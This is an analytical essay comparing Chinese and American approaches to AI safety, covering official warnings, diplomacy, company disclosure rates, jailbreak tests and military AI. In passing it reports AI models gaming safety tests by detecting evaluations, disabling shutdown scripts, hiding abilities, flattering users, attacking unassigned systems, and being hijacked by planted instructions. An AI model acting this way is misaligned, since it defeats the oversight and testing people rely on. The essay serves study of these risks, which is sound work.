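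The party uses *Qiushi* to tell its officials how to think, so by Pipes's rule the warning deserves more weight than a diplomat's speech. But the journal published it three days before Xi met Trump, and the editors knew that foreigners would read it too. The Chinese phrase is also looser than the English one. Some Chinese readers take it to mean a burst of intelligence, without the runaway self-improvement that English speakers usually have in mind. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers still largely regard AI as a powerful technology that governments can manage.

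### What the foreign ministry dismissed

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good global governance of AI. Many commentators thought he was dismissing the call for a slowdown or the danger itself. Thorbecke, for instance, writes that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering.

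According to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), a reporter asked Guo about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Guo's quoted answer rejects the idea that China is the danger, but it does not deny that AI could escape control. TC260 published its warning about that risk on the same day.

The state press also reported the American warnings. On 10 September the website of a national newspaper carried a *Global Times* report that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translates the report in *2026*. Chinese censors evidently allow discussion of human extinction by AI.

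Beijing refused a slowdown on American terms. Amodei wanted the democracies to slow down only as far as their lead allowed and to keep the chip controls, so his plan would have left China in second place. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal role in setting the standards. Neither shows how Beijing would respond to an offer that left the two countries level.

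Chinese writers also doubt that American calls for a slowdown are sincere. The *Global Times* pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion in a stock market listing, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power. One analyst it interviewed called the slowdown an attempt by the front-runners to turn a short lead into a lasting barrier. The newspaper quoted David Sacks, a former White House AI official, in support.

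A state newspaper risks nothing by attacking an American company, but scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai had made a more careful version of the case in June, when Anthropic first suggested that laboratories slow down or pause. Their paper *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had filed for its listing three days before the proposal and released two new models five days after it. The scholars doubted that a pause could work even if everyone meant well, because a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre, no independent body exists to check, and the models would change several times while diplomats negotiated.

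Americans doubt China for the same reasons. Each side expects the other to keep developing AI in secret and treats the other's talk of safety as a tactic. The spiral model would predict this suspicion, though neither side is unreasonable, since Anthropic did keep releasing models and China does refuse to slow down. But an American official who concludes from China's refusal that it does not care about safety makes the same mistake as a Chinese official who concludes from Anthropic's releases that its fears are fake.

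### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI was a minor topic at their May meeting in Beijing. Neither government's official summary explicitly mentioned technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. But Bessent said that the two sides would discuss AI security. CFR's *What Trump and Xi Didn’t Settle in Beijing, With Nicholas Burns* attributes the American side's decision to worry that terrorists and criminals might use a model like Mythos, and compares the moment to the talks with Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

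The White House announced that Xi's visit to Washington in September had produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, and a channel through which each government could tell the other about AI incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* had reported the launch of an AI dialogue in May, and *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) again reported the start of one in September, so progress over the summer must have been slow. Neither government agreed to slow anything down. Before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he said China felt the same way.

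The two sides added little at Shenzhen in November. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's summary has one line on the subject, about better communication, preventing security risks and keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent reported the only specific point, which was about keeping people involved in major military decisions.

The incident channel, though modest, is the most useful of these steps. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing points out that an AI system's failure may look like a deliberate attack, and that the speed of such systems leaves little time to find out which it is. Better communication would reduce that danger even between governments that had no intention of slowing AI development. It would also work without much trust, whereas a limit on training would need inspections.

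We can learn almost nothing from the meetings about whether Beijing would match American restraint, because Washington never offered any. Trump and Xi may simply have agreed that neither wanted to stop. The formula for the American lead includes *R*, the months that China would give up in response to American restraint, and *R* is still unmeasured.

### Scientists who warn and build

Chinese scientists have signed some of the strongest international warnings about AI. Several signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2024 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a Turing Award winner, joined the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio and others in Beijing to propose "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

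Signing carries little risk for a Chinese professor when state documents express the same concern, and it doesn't commit any company to anything. The signatures still refute the claim that nobody in China takes loss of control seriously. It is much less clear whether the signatories can influence what companies build, and Lee thinks the security and industrial ministries far outrank them.

People who build AI models have more to lose by calling them dangerous. Tang Jie co-founded Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), one of China's leading AI companies. Thorbecke quotes him as saying that countries would have to work together to make recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, safe "for all the world". But jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain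 idea".

Tang's position is much like Amodei's. Both men warn about AI, call for rules that would bind their competitors as well, and keep building it. If that makes Tang insincere, it makes Amodei insincere too. A sceptic could fairly say that neither warning is strong evidence of concern until somebody gives up a product because of it.

Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who feels obliged to join what he calls a "cruel arms race", is fatalistic for a different reason: he expects AI to destroy his own career. Americans may misread his blog post as the despair of a man who expects a catastrophe and builds AI anyway. He also fears that a few companies will own the best AI and everyone else will have to make do with a feeble version. He sees giving powerful models away as the safeguard, though someone who mainly feared loss of control would have reason to hesitate over that.

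Liu's post also shows some of what Chinese writers can say about AI. After comparing one possible future to communism, he stopped and told readers he was worried about the censors. He wrote much more freely about the companies, likening an Anthropic monopoly on the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Zhang found the post still online five days later, after sympathetic coverage in the Chinese press, including a state-owned outlet. DeepSeek had neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to remove it. Liu could complain about the race and the Americans with few consequences, but calling the Party's own adoption targets reckless would be a harder test of what an engineer can say.

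Chinese developers may also be less alarmed because they expect AI to be less powerful. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that the Chinese AI community is less concerned with self-improvement or an intelligence explosion than with practical applications. According to jacquesthibs, the companies now seem convinced that AI will match human abilities, but not that it will far exceed them. People who expect only human-level AI can sincerely worry about jobs, fraud and cyberattacks without seeing much reason to fear for human survival. If so, their views on risk could change quickly if their forecast did. The companies' recent talk of self-training models suggests that the forecast may already be changing.

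### What surveys can tell us

The Chinese public seems much more positive about AI than the American public. In a spring 2024 Ipsos poll of 32 countries, 83 percent of respondents in China and 39 percent in the United States agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. The poll probably overstates the difference, because Ipsos questioned people online and its Chinese respondents are more urban, better educated and better off than the country as a whole.

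The question also has little to do with cutting safety corners. Someone who likes a translation app may still want the government to test powerful models strictly, and may like the app partly because they assume the government already does. The figures do suggest Chinese leaders face less public pressure to slow AI down than American politicians do. If so, caution in China will have to come mainly from officials, companies and courts.

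Online comments are a poorer guide to public opinion. Zhang found overwhelming support for Liu on the sites where Chinese technologists gather, with some users calling Amodei's warnings alarmist and others calling Anthropic "techno-fascist". But people who comment on a viral post don't represent the public, and censors remove some of what they write. The comments are better evidence about the engineers who follow American research closely, a small but important group. Zhang thinks many of them have come to see American talk of safety as simply hostility to China. If she is right, a warning from an American laboratory may now make them less careful, because they assume it is a trick.

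More than half of the AI researchers in a survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Separate figures would be needed to show that most Chinese researchers agree. Tang and Xiao, for example, both want cooperation with the Americans, but neither asks for a halt.

### Are the official words cheap?

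Sceptics raise two objections to these official warnings. The first is that issuing them requires no sacrifice. A government that wanted to look responsible, win votes at the United Nations or blunt American criticism would publish much the same documents as one that was afraid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frightened government would publish a warning about loss of control 90 percent of the time, and one concerned only with its image would do so 60 percent of the time. Seeing the warning would then raise the odds that the fear is real by only half. An American who thought real fear unlikely should now consider it somewhat more likely, but still unlikely.

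The admissions are more informative because a government concerned about its image would seldom point out the weaknesses of its own industry's open models or tell the domestic press that it lacked proper tests. The planned law could be even more informative if it forced companies to delay a profitable release.

The second objection is that "safety" is a cover for censorship, and Chen's essay and the content rules show that much of it is. A censor has little reason to write about models that fake their test results unless he is also worried about the models, but he may well be. A system that hides its abilities from a safety tester could hide its political leanings from a censor in the same way, so even an official who cares only about forbidden topics has some use for research into deceptive models. But training a chatbot to avoid certain subjects does nothing to stop an agent from breaking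 into a computer network.

Thorbecke makes the best reply to the sceptics. She writes that Beijing is "notoriously obsessed with control" and has little incentive to let autonomous machines run unchecked if they might threaten the Party's hold on power. Her argument requires only that Chinese leaders look after themselves, even if they are neither humane nor truthful. It also fits the care that Soviet leaders took with their nuclear warheads.

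The Soviet record also shows a weakness in this reply. The same leaders neglected their reactors because they did not see a reactor as a threat to themselves until one exploded. A party obsessed with control will guard against the dangers it recognises, and Chen listed a fake video of a leader first. Over the past year, officials have moved towards recognising runaway AI as a danger too in their writing. But the adoption targets have not changed, and the officials who must meet them will be judged on how many people use agents by 2027.

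Fear of losing control could also lead the Party to bring the strongest laboratories under closer command, keep their models closed and spend heavily on making those models follow instructions. That would lower the chance of a Chinese accident, but it would not reassure Americans, because it would also give the government a more reliable tool for its other aims.

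## What Chinese AI companies do before releasing a model

The best-supported part of the case against China is that its AI companies do little safety work, although several began to do noticeably more in the second half of 2026. Official Chinese documents now describe AI models that disable a shutdown script or hide their abilities from testers, but they don't show whether Chinese companies check for such behaviour before releasing a model. For years, most of the companies published almost nothing about such checks either. American government testers also found leading Chinese models easier to misuse than American ones.

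### How little the companies publish

The broadest count comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models. SemiAnalysis found published safety results that it could match to a particular model for 31 releases, or 3.6 percent. Only nine releases had results by launch day. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases.

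Thorbecke describes this figure as the share of releases "accompanied by" a safety report, but most of the 31 results appeared after launch, so only 1.1 percent of releases fit her description. The figure can also understate how careful the companies are. The nine companies released 857 models in under six years, or about 95 each, and most of these must have been small models, specialised versions or updates far from the frontier. A company that published a careful report on its best model and nothing on the other 94 would score about 1 percent. The companies may also have run tests that they kept private.

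Counting companies instead of models gives a somewhat more favorable result. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluation results. None had disclosed tests of whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but its figure is consistent with the SemiAnalysis count, because a company is included in the three if it has published even one result.

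Even a published test may come too late to affect a release. DeepSeek made its R1 model available for anyone to download in January 2025 and published safety tests of it in the journal *Nature* eight months later, that September.

Chinese companies do some private testing because they must show regulators that a public chatbot will avoid forbidden content. The technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, also does some broader testing. In 2025 it assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated them by risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It published most of the results without naming the models. Developers can learn from anonymous results, but customers cannot use them to avoid a dangerous model, and a bad score does not embarrass the company that earned it.

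### 94 percent against 8 percent

Outsiders can test a Chinese model once it is public. The best-known result comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI. CAISI gave models plainly malicious requests, worded with a common jailbreaking technique to get around the models' training to refuse. DeepSeek's R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1, complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested alongside it.

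Later results are less dramatic but also show weaker safeguards in Chinese models than in American ones. An independent assessment from April 2026, cited by Anthropic, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. When CAISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models. But GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. It also seemed harder to hijack with instructions planted in a web page or file to make an AI agent obey them instead of its user. The 94 percent figure, which American critics still quote, describes one company's model from the spring of 2025.

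How much harm a model can do depends on both how often it complies with malicious requests and how useful its answers are, so a compliance rate alone doesn't measure it. In an invented example, a weak model complies with 94 percent of malicious requests, but only 1 percent of its answers would help a criminal. A stronger model complies with 8 percent, but 20 percent of its answers would help. Out of 10,000 requests, the weak model gives 94 useful answers and the stronger one gives 160.

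Nor does a low rate stop a persistent user. If a model complies with 8 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.92^*k*,

which is 57 percent after ten attempts. A company that runs the model on its own servers can notice someone trying ten times and close the account, but nobody can do this for a model running on the user's own computer.

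Jailbreak tests measure how easily a model can be misused, which is only part of what Americans fear from Chinese AI. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies were preventing. A model could answer every request about nerve gas without ever sabotaging its own shutdown, or the reverse. CAISI's result is good evidence that DeepSeek put little effort into training its model to refuse, but only indirect evidence about alignment.

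Tests for misalignment are harder to interpret. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, adapted an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional scenario where something threatens its goals or continued operation. The laboratory found that several Chinese models could tell when they were being tested and changed their behaviour. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on this "evaluation awareness". DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

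A good score on a safety test is less reassuring if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. For example, if a model suspects a test in 60 percent of trials and always behaves well in those, an overall misbehavior rate of 4 percent means that it misbehaves in 10 percent of the remaining trials. This concern applies at least as much to American models, since *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had been almost unaware of tests a few months earlier and were only now approaching the American level.

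### When the weights are public

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, points out that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that its developer cannot recall the model. CAISI gives a similar warning about GLM-5.2, although that model resists jailbreaks better.

The gap between 94 percent and 8 percent matters less than it seems to for a determined criminal, who can retrain either kind of open model until it hardly ever refuses. Refusals still stop casual users and people who reach the model through an ordinary app. But for the worst kinds of misuse, the important questions are whether the model ever learned the dangerous skill and whether the developer should have released it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers decide case by case whether to release a model openly, and do so only when they have credible evidence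 that the risks can be managed.

A Chinese company that lets anyone download a strong model after little testing takes a bigger risk than an American company that sells access to an equally strong model after equally little testing, because the American company can fix its mistake. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched the ability of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to work as agents in June 2026, and anyone could download it. The Trump administration was then still debating how Anthropic should release two stronger models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

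Open release was never unique to China. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how many Chinese laboratories built their early models on Llama, which the American company Meta had released openly. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models*, Graham Webster infers that Chinese officials did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He notes that open models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may win China some goodwill. If the government allows open release because it considers the danger small compared with these benefits, it may be wrong about the danger, but that doesn't mean it is indifferent to it.

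### Promises and thresholds

Some Chinese companies had promised to do better well before 2026. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris the following February. Each agreed to define the level at which it would consider severe risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16, but MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. None of the three had published such a framework by the deadline, and Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft.

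In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge organised by an industry alliance to set up safety teams and have testers attack their models before release. Unlike the Seoul agreement, the pledge did not set any level of danger at which a company would have to stop. Five months later, DeepSeek released R1-0528, the model that complied with 94 percent of CAISI's requests. The pledge may have changed DeepSeek's internal practices, but it had not made this model hard to misuse.

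The most detailed Chinese thresholds come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, which published a risk framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework analyzes each danger by where people would use the model, who or what would cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. It also sets two lines for test results. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, where its developer can release it routinely and keep monitoring it. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model passes the red line, the developer should suspend its release or development.

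The laboratory applied the framework to Chinese and American models that year. None crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or for AI research that escapes human control. Most were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people. The testers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons. In a later round, they added 17 harder hacking scenarios. They also found that newer reasoning models were significantly more persuasive.

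This is serious work, and much like what American companies do under their own frameworks. But an institute that sets a red line cannot make DeepSeek or Alibaba observe it. The China AI Safety and Development Association has the same limitation. Leading institutions launched it at the Paris summit, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, and presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as a coalition of existing organisations that mostly represents China abroad. That role is different from testing companies' models before release.

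### What changed in 2026

Zhipu moved first, carrying out security reviews before it released GLM-5.3 in August and then releasing the weights in stages. A staged release gives the developer and selected outsiders time to find problems while the developer can still stop the release. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) also reports that Zhipu was making a "billion-dollar" bet on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This research might one day reveal when a model is hiding its aims, though a plan to fund it is still far from a working method.

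In October Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department and that Moonshot was curbing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot reduced this ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful to attackers, according to Chang (2026) in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*.

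These two decisions deserve more weight than another round of refusal training. A user can strip out refusals in an afternoon, but restoring a skill the model never properly learned takes data, computing power and some expertise. The decisions also make the models less useful to programmers who want to find security holes in their own code. Nobody has published figures on how many customers Moonshot or Tencent lost, so it is hard to say how much they sacrificed. The companies may also have been responding to Beijing's fear of cyberattacks on Chinese infrastructure. If so, the government deserves part of the credit, but the safety benefit is the same.

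Tencent also published an 81-page system card for Hy4 that included independent evaluations of frontier risks. Thorbecke describes Tencent as the first major Chinese AI company to provide these. When it launched the model on 4 November, Tencent (2026) promised the card and the weights "in the coming days". The card would have come too late to count under SemiAnalysis's strictest measure, which requires results to be public at launch. That would be a harsh judgment if the card came out before the weights, since Tencent could still have held the weights back.

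DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control, the test most relevant to Amodei's claim about alignment. But the model had been public since at least June, when Neo Research's results on it appeared. If DeepSeek ordered the assessment in the autumn, it could not have recalled the copies already downloaded after a bad result. Such a result could still influence how DeepSeek builds and releases its next model.

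Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed. This is the case where safety and commercial motives are hardest to separate, because a company can charge for access to a closed model. In May, Anthropic had noted that Chinese companies were moving toward closed models, but it did not suggest that safety was the reason.

Thorbecke welcomes these steps as a break with the past but doubts that they will be enough. SemiAnalysis's 3.6 percent figure leaves out most of them because its count ended on 15 September. Most of the steps address misuse. In May, Concordia AI reported from its monitoring of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Tencent, Moonshot and Zhipu then also did most of their work on misuse. Meanwhile, a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five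 leading open-weight models and found that the basic building blocks of a loss of control were already present.

### The same measures applied to American companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, assesses American and Chinese companies on the same indicators. It collects the evidence, and a panel of independent experts awards the grades. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received grades in the C range. All the others were in the D range, including Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba from China and xAI and Meta from the United States. The institute concluded that even the best performers lacked the concrete safeguards and independent oversight that such powerful systems require.

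By July 2026, the French company Mistral ranked last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and xAI had slipped. The index described poor safety practice as a global problem rather than a regional one. Grouping companies as "American" or "Chinese" therefore hides much of the variation between them. The leading company's safety grade would fall if Anthropic paused and Zhipu took its lead, but the grades of late 2025 suggest that little would change if Zhipu took the lead from xAI.

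The index relies heavily on what companies publish, which counts against Chinese companies. An earlier edition acknowledged that Chinese business culture puts less emphasis on companies publicly regulating themselves, and that China already has binding AI rules. The index can also overrate the leading American companies, which write many safety policies, because a company can write a good policy and then break it.

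American companies have not always kept to their own standards of disclosure. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety document for it about three weeks later. That July, xAI released Grok 4, which it called the most intelligent model in the world, and published a safety report about six weeks later. Both releases fail the measure on which Chinese companies scored 1.1 percent.

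The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident was a more serious failure, because AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. It involved one of the three companies with the best grades, so more testing and longer system cards evidently do not guarantee that a company can control what it builds. Thorbecke adds that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

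The number of such incidents is poor evidence that American companies are more careless than Chinese ones. American companies run the most capable systems, so they will meet new failures first, and the public knows about many of these failures only because the companies disclosed them. A Chinese company might have had a similar accident and told nobody. American companies look for alignment risks more often and publish more of what they find, but they have not prevented such incidents.

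The American advantage is much clearer on refusals. CAISI's American reference models included gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, so the extra filters that companies run on their own servers cannot fully explain the difference. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, but other testers can download the same models and repeat its work.

### Why is the gap there?

Critics of China tend to attribute the gap to unwillingness. Their strongest evidence is how little effort some of the missing work would have taken. A company that can train a frontier model can run a public set of malicious requests through it and post the score the same day. Ignorance is also a weak explanation. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a researcher who trains AI agents said that his team took some of its cues on safety from Western institutions such as METR, an American evaluator.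 The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that one big Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads the American safety debate every day and files a report.

But the same account makes it hard to believe that safety is generally ignored. Chinese researchers published a couple of AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Many of those papers come from universities and institutes that don't release the leading models, so the growth shows that China has more people who could do safety work, but it doesn't show that the companies were asking them to do it.

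A second explanation is that Chinese companies lack computing power and staff. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that even the top Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia's chips, while American controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive to produce Chinese chips at scale. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that works around this shortage in everything from hardware to safety. Safety tests take chip time away from training models and serving customers, and that time is harder to spare when chips are scarce.

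A shortage of resources explains some missing tests better than others. Testing whether a model would really help someone make a pathogen may take biologists, a controlled trial and months of work, while a refusal test needs none of these. A shortage is also a better explanation for small laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot than for Tencent or Alibaba. Anthropic published its first framework for catastrophic risks in September 2023, when it had a few hundred employees. Tencent had more than 100,000 employees and did not publish an evaluated frontier system card until three years later. Since Tencent had the resources to do so earlier, it must have lacked a sufficient reason.

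One likely reason, which Lee gives, is that Chinese developers worry most about breaking the rules on political content. R1-0528 illustrates this. DeepSeek knew how to make a model refuse, because it had trained its models to avoid politically sensitive subjects, but it applied this skill much less thoroughly to crime. If Lee is right, the planned AI law could improve testing quickly, provided regulators check for dangerous abilities as seriously as they check for banned political content.

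Competition also discourages testing before release. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes China's domestic market as brutal. A company that delays a model for a month of testing risks losing users to a competitor that doesn't, whatever either company thinks about safety. American companies face this pressure too, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have a commercial reason to write safety documents, because some of their customers are large businesses that ask for them.

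The most charitable explanation is that Chinese models were until recently not dangerous enough to need much testing. In June 2026, David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gave nine months as the upper figure, citing export controls and an American crackdown on distillation. A company that is behind can read the system cards of models released months earlier and learn roughly what its own next model will be able to do. If an American model with the same abilities has been on sale for months without causing a disaster, skipping some tests is less reckless than it would have been for the American company.

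The timing gives this some support. Anthropic showed in April that a model could find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came close to the frontier in June, and Zhipu released its next model in stages in August. Moonshot and Tencent then reduced their models' hacking abilities. Companies indifferent to danger at any level would have had less reason to act just as the danger grew.

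But a nine-month lag cannot explain a delay of several years. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023 and had let an outside group test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. Tencent's card for Hy4, the first from a major Chinese company with independent evaluations of frontier risks, came 44 months later. For nearly two of those years, Chinese companies had been releasing models better than GPT-4. Millions of people had used GPT-4, so these companies could reasonably assume that its abilities were safe, but not that the new abilities they were adding were safe, or that a version anyone could retrain would be, since OpenAI had never released GPT-4's weights.

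No single explanation fits all nine companies. Shortages probably explain much of the missing biological testing at the smaller ones, and the capability lag probably explains some of the calm before 2026. The best explanation for the missing refusal scores and safety reports at the large companies is that neither regulators nor customers penalised them for this. Their past practice was thin, but it doesn't show that they would knowingly accept a high chance of disaster. Critics would have a much stronger case if a company had released a model's weights after its own testers warned of a serious danger, as the Soviet reactor designers ignored the warning about the control rods. No such case is publicly known, though a company that tests little rarely receives such warnings.

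## Military AI: does either side accept weaker safeguards?

Americans make the race claim most harshly about weapons, arguing that an unscrupulous enemy will let machines decide whom to kill and will win because its machines act faster than American officers can. Anthropic came close to this argument in its May 2026 paper, warning that a government with a new model could deploy a new capability in autonomous targeting or swarm coordination "in weeks, not years". In The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, the former intelligence official Aaron Estes predicted that once models are good enough, "willingness to use AI in real-world workflows" will be among the factors that matter more than model quality. The same article says that armed forces take years to absorb AI, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate of weeks.

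Letting a machine choose targets is also different from cutting safety corners. One army might test an autonomous weapon for five years before fielding it. Another might require an officer to approve every strike, but give her only four seconds and a recommendation she cannot check. The second army has weaker safeguards, even though a human formally approves each strike.

### Why commanders want weapons that work

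Military commanders have a selfish reason to insist on testing AI. Drones that misidentify their targets may kill a commander's own troops or start a fight he wanted to avoid, whereas a faulty model released by a company mostly harms strangers.

That reason weakens when the enemy jams communications. Suppose a drone must get a person's approval by radio before it fires. The link works with probability *c*, and the drone then hits the right target with probability *h* and never hits a wrong one. An autonomous version needs no link. It hits the right target with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *e*. If the commander thinks one wrong hit cancels out *w* good ones, he will prefer the autonomous drone when

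*a* − *ew* > *ch*.

Suppose, with invented values, that *h* is 0.9, *a* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.1. If the link works 95 percent of the time, the controlled drone scores 0.855, and even a commander who cares nothing about wrong hits will choose it. If jamming cuts *c* to 0.5, the controlled drone scores only 0.45, and the autonomous one is better for anyone whose *w* is below 1.5. Only *w* reflects the commander's scruples. The other variables describe the equipment and the enemy, so an American who sees a Chinese autonomous drone can't tell whether its owners are callous or expect jamming. The US Army expects jamming too, and in March 2026 it announced a project to build AI that works when communications fail.

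A surprise attack also gives both sides reasons to accept weaker safeguards. The attacker can tolerate many failures while the defender is unprepared, and the defender may have too little time for a person to approve each shot. The fear of being disarmed first is even more dangerous, because a force that expects to lose its headquarters within minutes has a reason to let weapons fire without orders. Soviet engineers designed the Dead Hand for that situation. China's People's Liberation Army plans to paralyse an enemy by striking its command posts, sensors and communications, so any opponent has a reason to build weapons that can keep fighting without them.

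### What the PLA is trying to buy

Chinese leaders describe military modernisation in three overlapping stages: mechanisation, "informatization" (networks and data), and "intelligentization" (using AI to decide faster and strike more precisely). They hope the last stage will let them catch up with the United States. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the PLA has never published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war.

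*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 unclassified requests for AI-related products that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many others were for software to help officers choose targets or plan operations. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapon.

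Later requests name commercial models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command an "unmanned cluster" of vehicles. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 that call for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Reuters found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that would recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention, but could not establish whether all the products had been built.

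Anthropic's May paper describes DeepSeek models as "deployed to coordinate swarms", but McFaul and Bresnick's document shows only that a unit asked for such a system. A program that keeps drones in formation also does not necessarily choose their targets. American analysts once mistook spare Soviet missiles for proof of a plan to fight a long nuclear war, when factories were overproducing. A procurement request is weaker evidence than a missile because the requested system may never be built.

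The requests also can't show what DeepSeek thinks of its military customers. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services, but a contractor could build on DeepSeek's open-weight models without asking the company. American testers found weak refusals in R1-0528, but these matter little to an army, which wants a model that obeys. An army should worry much more about whether an enemy could hijack the model by planting instructions in the reports or images the model reads.

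### Chinese officers' doubts about AI

PLA specialists write about AI malfunctions, which suggests that the PLA is not indifferent to them. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles, of which 20 were by people at PLA institutions and 16 by people in the defence industry. Many of the writers feared that untrustworthy AI would fire on friendly forces, kill civilians, or start or escalate a war. They complained that the PLA lacked standards for testing intelligent weapons, that tests were expensive, and that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Some wanted to counter jamming with more autonomy, others with better networks.

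Other studies of Chinese texts have similar findings. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* finds Chinese theorists enthusiastic about AI but aware that data can be unreliable and that machines can act beyond human control. A Lawfare article reports that most of the Chinese scholars it covers worry about AI and escalation. In 2026, according to the South China Morning Post, the *PLA Daily* warned that AI systems tend to flatter their users and could confirm a commander's prejudices instead of showing him alternatives, a danger that remains even when a human makes every decision.

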